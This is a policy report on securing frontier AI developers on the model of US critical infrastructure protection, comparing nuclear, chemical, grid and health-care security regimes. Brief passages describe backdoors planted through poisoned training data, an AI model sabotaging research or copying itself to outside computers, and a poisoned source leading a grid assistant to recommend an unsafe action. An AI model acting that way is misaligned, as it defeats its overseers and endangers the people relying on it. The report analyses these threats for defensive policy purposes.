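# Securing AI Systems on the Model of Critical Infrastructure Protection

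## What is critical infrastructure protection, and what would it protect in AI?

Critical infrastructure protection is the work governments and companies do to keep a country's essential systems running through attacks and accidents. These systems include power grids, waterworks, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and payment networks. In the United States, private firms own much of this infrastructure, so officials spend much of their effort persuading, helping or compelling owners to protect it. Since about 2024, researchers, policy groups and some AI companies have proposed extending this protection to frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, and to their data centres.

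Governments take an interest in private equipment because its failure can hurt many people besides the owner. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers stopped production. The utility covered only its own losses.

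### The definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, 42 U.S.C. 5195c, defines it as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition depends on the consequences of losing an asset, not how likely an attack is. Because it includes virtual assets, a computer file could in principle qualify.

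Presidential directives divide American critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear, transport, and water. AI has no sector of its own, although the information technology sector includes software developers and hardware makers. Designation is a government's formal decision to treat a sector, company or facility as critical infrastructure.

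In the European Union, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 requires member states to identify the operators of essential services in eleven sectors. The NIS2 Directive, also from 2022, sets cybersecurity duties for these operators and many other firms. The United Kingdom uses the term critical national infrastructure for the facilities, systems and networks whose loss or compromise would badly damage essential services, national security or the working of the state.

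### The protection cycle

Critical infrastructure protection runs in a cycle. Officials and owners identify the assets that matter and rate how much harm would follow if each one failed. They set security controls, which are individual safeguards such as a locked cage around a server or a background check on the person who holds the key to it. Someone then checks that the controls are in place and penalises owners who have neglected them. Firms and agencies share warnings across the industry, rehearse their response to an attack, and use what they learn in the next cycle.

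The Department of Homeland Security struggled for years to identify critical assets. Its national list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. Congress ordered a more selective list in 2007, and by May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. Even so, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the national effort within the department, told government auditors that the results were of little use. CISA's Nick Andersen has described an approach that prioritizes specific systems, such as grid connections or health-care databases, over whole industries, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

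For the selective list, officials rated each candidate on four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. These measures suit a dam or a chemical tank because engineers can model the flood or gas cloud that a failure would cause. Some states declined to take part because they lacked the expertise to model more complicated systems.

A compliance regime consists of controls, checks and penalties, and an authority to run them. RAND, an American research organisation, studied such regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries and found that compliance depends on four elements: leadership with the capacity to act, security requirements, verification and enforcement. A sector designated as critical infrastructure does not automatically have all four. American policy has generally favoured voluntary cooperation, which leaves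 owners with final responsibility for their own assets. Designation alone therefore gives a sector advice and meetings with officials, but does not necessarily subject it to inspection.

Firms share warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies that pool threat and incident reports from one sector. Firms hesitate to report a breach that could damage their reputation or bring a lawsuit. From 2006 the department exempted meetings between officials and companies from the usual open-meeting rules. It ended that arrangement in March 2025 and was finalising a replacement in early 2026, according to press reports. Rehearsals range from a discussion around a table to an attack by a red team, a group hired or assigned to break into an organisation to test its defences.

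### Three ideas with similar names

Work on AI and critical infrastructure may address any of three subjects. The first is infrastructure operators' use of AI. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and incident tickets. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a hurried engineer carries it out. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) raise the same concern about the United States, where they see operators adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Both works aim to protect infrastructure such as the grid or the waterworks, and treat AI as a possible route for attackers.

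A different proposal would designate AI companies as infrastructure and protect the companies and their data centres. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out the case for a new AI sector. Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups were still lobbying for designation in November 2026.

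Developers and governments can also use the methods of infrastructure protection without designating AI systems as critical infrastructure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, and share what they know about foreign threats with AI companies. Nevo also proposes that CISA develop screening for staff with sensitive access, citing nuclear regulation as a precedent. This report covers both designation and infrastructure-style security without it, and discusses AI used to operate infrastructure only where it bears on them.

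### What an AI developer has to protect

Security specialists sort attacks by whether the victim loses confidentiality (through theft), integrity (through tampering), or availability (through interruption). A frontier developer has six main kinds of asset, and they do not all face the same danger.

Model weights need protection from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses only on weights because they concentrate the computing power, data and research that went into them. A thief avoids the cost of training, which at the time was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen copy takes only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent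 per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. A company can still restrict copying and watch for it, because the files run to terabytes and most work with a model does not require free access to all of them.

Theft is also the main threat to algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how behind a model, and many of them lack the bulk of model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to make much use of a stolen method, but can then apply it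 to every later model, which makes some methods more valuable than any single set of weights. The experts consulted for the study worried most about human intelligence work, in which spies bribe or coax staff or get their own people hired.

Training data is a less attractive target for theft because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Tampering is the greater danger. An attacker who plants doctored examples can teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen cue. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-defended developers, acknowledges that the best available defences cannot reliably detect examples planted by a sophisticated adversary.

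A training run, the long computation that turns data into weights, faces the same danger. If a run is interrupted, engineers can usually restart it from a saved state, though they lose time and money. If someone has quietly altered the run, they may finish with a model that only appears sound. Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security, giving the example of a backdoor that a foreign state plants and saves for wartime, which would not reduce the developer's peacetime profits. Thiergart and colleagues add a threat that older industries never had to consider, an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself to outside computers. They treat this as a form of insider threat, which is harm done by a person or system that already has authorised access.

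The main threat to computing hardware (chips and the data centres that house them) is interruption. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to builders and operators, lists three things that attract foreign adversaries: concentrated sensitive data, export-controlled chips, and control systems that an intruder can manipulate. An intruder who shuts off the cooling stops every model running in the hall. Tampering is a lesser danger, but a component altered before delivery can leak or corrupt the data that passes through it.

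Interruption is the main danger to the running service through which customers use a model. The harm grows as more banks, hospitals and agencies rely on the same few providers. Through distillation, a rival can also slowly steal the model's abilities without breaking in, by training a second model on its outputs.

The statutory definition fits some of these assets better than others. It refers to incapacity and destruction, so a disabled data centre clearly qualifies if enough depends on it. Stealing model weights causes neither, because the owner can still use them. The harm comes later and elsewhere, from what the thief does with the copy, so estimates of deaths or evacuation times are of little help in rating it. Grid planners build in spare capacity so that losing one station matters less, and a cloud operator can do the same for a running service, but every spare copy of secret weights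 is one more thing to steal. Reactor operators face a more similar problem, because they must guard nuclear material as well as keep the power on.

### How strong an attacker?

The protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to break in. Later proposals build on a scale from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The scale pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. For example, a developer at SL3 can probably stop attacks up to OC3.

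| Security level and attacker class | Resources for one operation | Example of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1, OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying leaked passwords on hundreds of companies |
| SL2, OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker who sells access to whatever network gives way |
| SL3, OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A ransomware gang, or a disgruntled senior researcher |
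| SL4, OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| SL5, OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The makers of Stuxnet |

RAND describes types of attacker and doesn't assign named groups to its classes, so the two named examples are approximate. Volt Typhoon is part of a wider Chinese campaign. The Washington Times (2026) reported a warning from US agencies that Chinese government hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site with no internet connection, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The gang and the disgruntled researcher are both in OC3 because a robust defence against either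 takes a similar investment.

RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and had the experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each safeguard to the lowest level whose corresponding attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. The experts agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. Several with national security backgrounds added that most high-end state operations never become public, so the public record understates what such attackers can do. The upper levels therefore rest more on judgement and are worded accordingly. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 ones.

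A defence that is "likely" to work can still fail, because the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If twenty such operations targeted one developer, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about one in three.

A level also applies to a particular asset rather than to a whole company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets and note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

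The budgets in the table date from 2024, and AI is increasing what attackers can do with the same money. ARI cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in early 2026. A year earlier, models had been finding them in single and double digits. A lone professional with $10,000 and such a model may now be too capable for OC2.

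## How do security rules work in other high-risk industries, and do they work?

Governments regulate security largely because a company pays the full price of its own protection but bears only part of the harm when that protection fails. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A firm that would lose $200 million in a breach saves an expected $12 million a year, so buying the safeguard would leave it $18 million a year worse off. Its managers may turn the safeguard down even if they understand the danger. If the same breach would cost society as a whole $2 billion, the safeguard saves an expected $120 million a year, four times its price.

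With these made-up figures, a regulator would have to make going without the safeguard cost the firm at least $18 million a year more than it does now. If inspectors visit every second year and always spot a missing safeguard, a fine of $36 million would be enough. If they reach one firm in a hundred each year, the fine would have to be $1.8 billion. A regulator can also withhold something the firm needs, such as a licence or a government contract.

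Competition adds to the problem because firms worry about bearing heavy security costs that their rivals avoid. Common rules ease that worry if each firm trusts that the others must follow them too.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, the RAND study that identified the four elements of a compliance regime, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared how American regimes try to change the way firms weigh their decisions. They later used the comparison to sketch regimes for AI developers. The study drew on case studies, published literature and 17 interviews, few of them with current AI company staff. The researchers say they reviewed seven regimes, but one of their tables lists eight.

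| Regime | Who runs it | What it protects | Why firms take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Nuclear power plants | A plant cannot operate without a licence |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Department of Homeland Security | Plants holding dangerous chemicals | Federal law, until July 2023 |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) | An industry body, NERC, with a federal regulator | The high-voltage power grid | Federal law since 2005 |
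| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Patients' records | Federal law |
| National Industrial Security Program (NISP) | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Classified information held by contractors | Condition of classified work |
| Defence contract clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Department of Defense (DoD) | Sensitive unclassified information held by contractors | Condition of defence contracts |
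| Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) | Federal government | Government data in commercial cloud services | Condition of selling to federal agencies |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) | An industry council | Payment card data | Industry rules for merchants, banks and processors |

Every regime had all four elements, though some elements were much weaker than others. An authority needs legal power, money and staff who understand the industry. Requirements set out what firms must protect and how. Verification can mean inspections, automated scans, incident reports or self-attestation, which is a firm's signed statement that it complies. Enforcement gives firms a reason to fix the problems that checks reveal, whether through a fine, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. HHS, for example, lists health-data breaches affecting more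 than 500 people on a public website often called the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues found that where one element was weak, fewer firms complied and more had gaps in their security.

### Electricity: voluntary rules that became law

Utilities share power across a connected grid, so one company's neglect can cause blackouts in its neighbours' territory. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Federal investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led the industry to create what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

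NERC had no legal power to make utilities follow its standards, and some did not fully follow them. It asked Congress for that power, and Congress granted it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history and forty years after the first one. NERC can now penalise companies that break the rules.

The industry still drafts the standards through NERC, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Mitch and colleagues count ten critical infrastructure protection standards, covering cyber and physical threats. Having the industry draft the standards draws on the knowledge of people who run the equipment, but it may also make the standards weaker. Government auditors found in 2019 that the cybersecurity standards did not cover everything in leading guidance.

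The payment card industry also had a weak-link problem, since one careless shop can expose card numbers that banks and other shops rely on. After widespread fraud, the industry wrote and enforced its own rules without waiting for Congress to act.

### Chemical plants: the government sets the goals

The Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them over a town. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the programme worked and what happened after it ended.

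A plant first reported any listed chemicals it held above set quantities. Officials estimated the consequences of an attack and assigned the riskiest plants to one of four tiers. In 2023 they rated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 per cent, as high-risk. Each of these plants wrote a security plan showing how it would meet 18 performance-based standards in areas such as perimeters, access, cybersecurity and staff checks. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan, and were then supposed to return every two years to check that the plant was following it.

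Each facility chose its own methods. A factory might fence its whole site, for example, while a university with one chemical laboratory could restrict entry to the laboratory's building alone.

Plants could not do all their own staff vetting, because only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. When the programme ended, officials were continuously checking about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas. The checks identified 13 people on the watchlist. Vetting cost the government about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person.

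The department seldom punished anyone. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) counts 3,553 compliance inspections from October 2013 to May 2018, two of which led to orders for corrective action. At one of the two plants, the security plan described a chain-link fence and an alarmed gate around the chemicals, but inspectors found neither. Both plants later fixed their problems. The department also issued five orders to plants that had failed to submit required information or an acceptable plan, with penalties totalling less than $39,000.

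Officials attributed the small number of corrective orders to their cooperative approach, which included advisory visits and phone calls before inspections. This is plausible because plants that receive help in advance can fix problems before the inspector arrives. But lenient inspections would also lead to few corrective orders, so the number of orders is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Representatives of seven of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed thought inspections had improved. Three complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently, which officials said was because the standards are flexible and the plants vary.

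CFATS ended on 28 July 2023 because its legal authority had an expiry date and Congress did not renew it in time. The House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for its summer break, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Since the expiry, the government has been unable to make plants report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans.

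CISA offered a voluntary programme called ChemLock in its place. The agency's active chemical security staff then fell from 214 to 52 in one year, and CISA cut most on-site assessments. Plant owners told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to vet staff voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, citing the legal and practical difficulties of doing so without a regulatory programme.

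### Nuclear power: security as a condition of operating

Nuclear plants face a more powerful regulator. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a federal licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke it if the plant breaks the rules. In the example at the start of this section, the threat of closure could easily outweigh the $18 million the firm saves by skipping the safeguard. A contractor under NISP, by comparison, can give up classified work if it finds the security rules too expensive.

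Closing a power plant is a drastic step, so the NRC also issues notices of violation, fines and orders, which it publishes on its website. Plants must report performance indicators and any event that could compromise security. The NRC sends its limited number of inspectors mainly where problems are serious or keep recurring, since they are most likely to find something wrong there.

The NRC also has to justify its demands. Its staff estimate the costs and benefits before it takes any action that would cost plant operators money, and it publishes proposed rules for public comment. Mitch and colleagues consider this kind of consultation important because firms are more likely to follow rules they helped shape and regard as fair.

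Nuclear and chemical security rules were meant to prevent a catastrophe, while the electricity and payment card rules followed repeated failures. Preventive rules are harder to justify to the people paying for them, because they have to rely on estimates of a disaster that has not happened. AI developers are in this position because there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing serious harm to the public.

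### Two types of standard

A prescriptive standard specifies the safeguard and how to use it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), for instance, recommended that contractors use passwords of at least 15 characters and lock accounts after three failed logins. An inspector can check compliance with either rule in minutes. A performance-based standard would require only that the contractor keep unauthorized people out of the account and show how it does so.

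Prescriptive standards suit firms that do similar things with similar equipment. Shops, banks and payment processors all handle the same kind of card data, so PCI DSS can set detailed rules for network access and testing. A firm can still use another method if it shows that the method achieves the same goal. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed NISP rules were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt.

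A security rule that works on one kind of equipment can cause problems on another. Locking an account after a few wrong passwords protects an office network from password guessing, but *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells et al., 2026) cites building-control devices on which lockouts kept operators out during an emergency. The paper also describes electronic locks that stay shut when they fail, which deters thieves but can trap people in a fire.

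Critics often say that prescriptive rules encourage "check-the-box" compliance, in which staff complete the required steps, assume the firm is secure and stop looking for other weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

Performance-based standards leave room for new methods and unusual sites, but they require more work from both firms and regulators. The firm has to assess its own risks, choose safeguards and explain the choice. Smaller health-care providers lacked the expertise for the risk assessments that HIPAA requires and struggled to complete them. The regulator then has to judge whether each plan is good enough, and two competent inspectors may disagree.

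Reviewing plans also takes time. In 2013 GAO estimated that the Department of Homeland Security would need seven to nine years to review about 3,120 chemical security plans. By 2015 the department had streamlined its reviews and cut the estimate for the remaining plans to nine to 12 months.

A standard that specifies only a goal, such as "secure your computers," should be as relevant now as it was in 2007, but firms still need current advice on how to meet it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its guidance on the chemical standards (CFATS), including cybersecurity, for more than ten years. The department had no routine process for updating the guidance and did not properly track its inspectors' cybersecurity training. CISA later set up a schedule for reviewing the guidance, but CFATS expired before CISA had carried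 out GAO's other five recommendations.

Flexible rules can also let a firm replace a safeguard with a document. A security directive required passenger railways to divide their computer networks into separate parts, so that an intruder in one could not easily reach the others. In 2024 the Transportation Security Administration proposed a performance-based rule that would have each railway run its own risk-management programme. Jablonski and colleagues regard this as a step backwards, because a railway could satisfy the rule with a plan to fix its weaknesses rather than a divided network. Their objection is strongest if the regulator accepts plans without testing them, since a regulator that demanded proof that the weaknesses had been fixed could get the same protection from either rule.

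Most regimes mix the two types of standard. A regulator might set exact rules for access to computers, where good practice is well established, and let firms decide how to detect a disloyal employee. Mitch and colleagues conclude that no single type of standard is best. Many regimes also set stricter requirements for firms that could do more harm. FedRAMP has low, moderate and high tiers, and NISP has separate requirements for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. Even so, many firms with fewer than 50 employees say the security rules keep them out of defence contracting.

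### What auditors found when they checked

The most consistent evidence from these industries is against self-attestation. DoD had let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity clause, which requires controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2019, DoD's inspector general examined nine contractors and found deficiencies including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and known vulnerabilities that no one had fixed.

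The auditors examined only nine firms, and did not choose them in a way that would let them generalise to all 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported more broadly that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements, and did not always know which contractors held sensitive information. In a separate case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud and an email server for almost two years because neither the agency nor the contractor dealt with it promptly.

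DoD responded with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, under which many contractors need an independent assessment to win contracts. The gap between what firms report and what assessors find may still be large. Jablonski and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of contractors claimed to comply with the NIST requirements, while only 30 per cent had passed a verified assessment. The survey came from a compliance vendor, which benefits when contractors think they need help.

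Health-care auditors found similar problems in a larger group. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers 166 health-care providers, insurers and clearinghouses. Auditors asked 63 of them for documents on two basic security tasks, analysing and managing the risks to patients' electronic records. They rated the risk analysis inadequate or worse at 54 organisations and the risk management inadequate or worse at 59. Thirteen organisations could not show a serious attempt at risk analysis.

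The auditors selected organisations at random within categories, so their results are more representative of the wider industry than the nine defence cases. However, they assessed documents and did not test the computers, so an organisation's security may be better or worse than its paperwork suggests.

These audits covered only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). Two of the eight concerned security, but both were administrative, so the audits did not cover physical or technical safeguards such as locks or encryption. As of November 2024, HHS had carried out no HIPAA audits since 2017, according to Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024).

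Staffing is part of the explanation. HIPAA applies to more than a million organisations, but the number of HHS investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose sharply. A typical clinic therefore has almost no chance of a routine audit. Its situation is close to the one-in-a-hundred case in the opening example, where only an enormous fine would make the safeguard worth buying.

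Automated checks reach many more firms, but their reliability depends on the tools. Firms that handle card payments use external scanners to check their networks for weaknesses. When independent researchers tested these scanners, some did not reliably detect known vulnerabilities. As a result, some firms received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

FedRAMP could not authorise cloud providers as fast as agencies wanted them, so some agencies used services it had not authorised. A sound check can therefore weaken security if it is slow, because people find a way around it.

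### Paperwork as a substitute for safety

The rules themselves may cause some of these failures. Jablonski and colleagues collected 292 American policy documents related to critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025. They sorted the documents by main requirement and by the stage of an attack addressed: preparing for it, withstanding it, recovering from it or adapting afterwards. Of the 218 requirements left after excluding general statements of strategy, 139 concerned preparation, and most of those dealt with administration or with procedures for buying and managing systems.

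The pattern was stronger for computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and brakes. The researchers found only eight requirements about recovery, and seven of them were about reporting the incident or coordinating the response. An operator could meet these requirements without showing that its equipment can return to a safe state when the computers fail. Requirements for withstanding an attack mostly referred operators to outside standards, and 28 of the 46 relied on general office-computing standards that do not cover how a failure would affect people nearby.

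The proposed remedy is to make operators present a structured argument, backed by engineering evidence, that the system will stay safe or return to safety during an attack. Operators would have to trace each safeguard to a particular hazard. This would be harder to fake than a checklist, but someone would still need the expertise to judge the argument.

The study has limits. The researchers started from a chart of defence policies, so military documents are over-represented, and they did the coding themselves. They also counted what documents require rather than what operators do, so the count may miss excellent backup controls that a power company has built without being required to.

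### Have the rules reduced breaches?

Inspections find weaknesses that firms have missed or left unfixed. CFATS inspectors found intrusion alarms that no one was monitoring, mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks, some of which needed to be fixed immediately. It is much harder to show that a regime led to fewer or less damaging attacks.

The Department of Homeland Security did not try to measure this for chemical plants. Its planned scoring system gave a plant points for each measure in its security plan, such as the type of fence, and compared the first version of the plan with the approved one. A plant that added a better fence would score higher whether or not an attacker would have come that way. In 2018, GAO urged the department to measure how much less vulnerable plants had become, but accepted that it is hard to separate one programme's effect from everything else that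 influences a plant.

When CFATS, the federal chemical security program, ended, the same plants went from compulsory inspections to none, which could have allowed a comparison of security with and without them. As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the change affected security. GAO asked for the old inspection records so it could study the effect, but CISA no longer kept them in a form GAO could readily use or rely on.

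The record in health care is no more encouraging. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that HHS's oversight of its audit programme had not been effective at improving cybersecurity. By July 2026 HHS had agreed on measures for judging the effect of its audits and had widened the audits to include physical and technical safeguards. The inspector general had also recommended that HHS make sure organisations promptly correct the problems auditors find, but closed that recommendation without HHS having carried it out.

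Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say which approach produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated firms resist attacks. They therefore judge a regime's effectiveness by compliance. Their findings are useful for designing a regime, but a firm can comply fully with a weak standard and still be easy to steal from.

More data would not settle the matter quickly, because serious breaches at any one firm are rare. In the opening example, a firm has a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without a breach if it lacks the safeguard and a 66 per cent chance if it has it, so a decade without a breach is weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Health care has enough organisations for the totals to reflect a change of that size, although better monitoring could raise the number of reported breaches even as security improves. Frontier AI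 has only a few developers, so a regulator could wait many years without learning much from the number of thefts.

GAO suggested a more direct method for chemical plants, which is to score each plant's vulnerability when it first submits a plan and again after inspectors have confirmed the new safeguards. A regulator could do this without waiting for an attack, as long as the score reflects how hard the plant is to break into rather than how many safeguards it has listed.

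## Should AI companies and data centres be designated critical infrastructure?

Designating an industry as critical infrastructure is a separate decision from regulating its security. In the United States, the chemical industry is still a designated sector even though the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which regulated security at chemical plants, have expired. Two American proposals from 2026 for AI start with designation and also call for security standards.

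### The case for a seventeenth sector

In August 2026, ARI asked the president to create an AI critical infrastructure sector through a national security memorandum. It would include the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of AI chips, and the platforms through which customers access models. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a think tank, proposes designating only AI data centres above the threshold in Executive Order 14318, which covers projects needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

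CISA has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector: whether its members perform a common function, whether disrupting them would cause debilitating harm, whether existing rules manage the risk poorly, and whether the members would benefit from coordinating with the government. The test of debilitating harm is the hardest to meet with evidence.

ARI argues that disruption would be debilitating because other industries rely on models built by a handful of companies. A flaw planted in one model could reach hospitals, banks and government agencies at the same time. In July 2025, for example, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The attacker tampered with a tool built around a model, not with the model's weights, so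 the case is better evidence of how far a corrupted product can spread than of how easy it is to corrupt a model.

Both organisations cite figures on AI use. In a 2024 survey, 64 per cent of federal employees said they used it several times a week or daily. The American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses as "high-impact", meaning that officials base significant decisions mainly on the output. These figures do not show how much people depend on AI. A clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot can write them without it, but a hospital that no longer employs enough people to read its scans may have to turn patients away if the AI fails. To apply the test properly, officials would need to know which services stop when a model goes offline and how long they take to recover. Pendleton and colleagues expect dependence to grow as AI displaces the workers who could otherwise step in.

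The evidence that data centres are targets is more direct. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. It also reports that protesters and anti-AI groups in the United States have used homemade explosives against generators and power equipment outside data centres. The Iranian strikes give only limited support for designation, because no legal framework sets out what the American government owes to American-owned data centres abroad, and designating a new critical infrastructure sector at home would not create one.

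Many of the weak points that ARI identifies are outside the data centre. An attacker could cut off a facility for months by destroying a large transformer at a nearby substation, or isolate several facilities at once by attacking an exchange where their internet traffic meets. AI clusters are unusually sensitive to network disruption, since losing even 0.1 per cent of data packets can stall a training run. However, the substations and exchanges already belong to the energy and communications sectors. A new sector could make someone responsible for the connections between them. The American Security Project says that no federal body covers the overlap between water systems and computing, although data centres need water for cooling. It proposes a permanent group of agencies to map such dependencies and run joint exercises.

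### What designation would change

Designation would give AI a lead agency, known as a Sector Risk Management Agency, to coordinate with companies and the rest of the government. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, other benefits include real-time threat intelligence, help responding to incidents, cybersecurity software and access to federal monitoring systems, often free of charge.

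For a developer worried about the theft of model weights, the intelligence may be the most useful. A company can buy its own software, but it has few ways to find out which foreign service is trying to recruit its staff. ARI also proposes that intelligence agencies estimate the risks to AI and that officials identify the most important companies for priority treatment.

Some benefits of designation are commercial. ARI suggests that the lead agency could coordinate financing, faster building permits and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Companies may therefore want the designation for reasons that have little to do with security.

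Designation alone would not give anyone the power to order a developer to protect its weights. The American Security Project describes the lead agencies as having authority to set minimum security requirements, but that authority has to come from a statute. A president can tell an agency to use its existing powers but cannot give it new ones over private firms. ARI accepts this limit in practice, because it separately asks Congress to have CISA audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

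Incident reporting comes closest to an automatic duty. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The requirement depends on detailed regulations, which the administration delayed until May 2026, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. In June, the American Security Project still described them as forthcoming. Designation may matter less for reporting than its supporters suggest, since a large developer or data centre operator could fall under the law as part of the information technology sector. The American Security Project complains that officials cannot fit the reporting rules to data centres while data centres have no sector of their own.

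### Doubts about a new sector

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, and Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expect the government to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure eventually. Both have doubts about how this would work. Hayden predicts a fight over which agency would lead, because every part of the government has to agree on the choice. ARI's Jessica Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA is the natural candidate because it already manages eight sectors and works across departments. But the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under the Trump administration.

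CISA may also lack the necessary staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA never replaced a chief AI officer who left in 2025, and that it did not get early access to Claude Mythos Preview when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know who should receive their threat intelligence. Chemical plant owners had described a similar problem to GAO.

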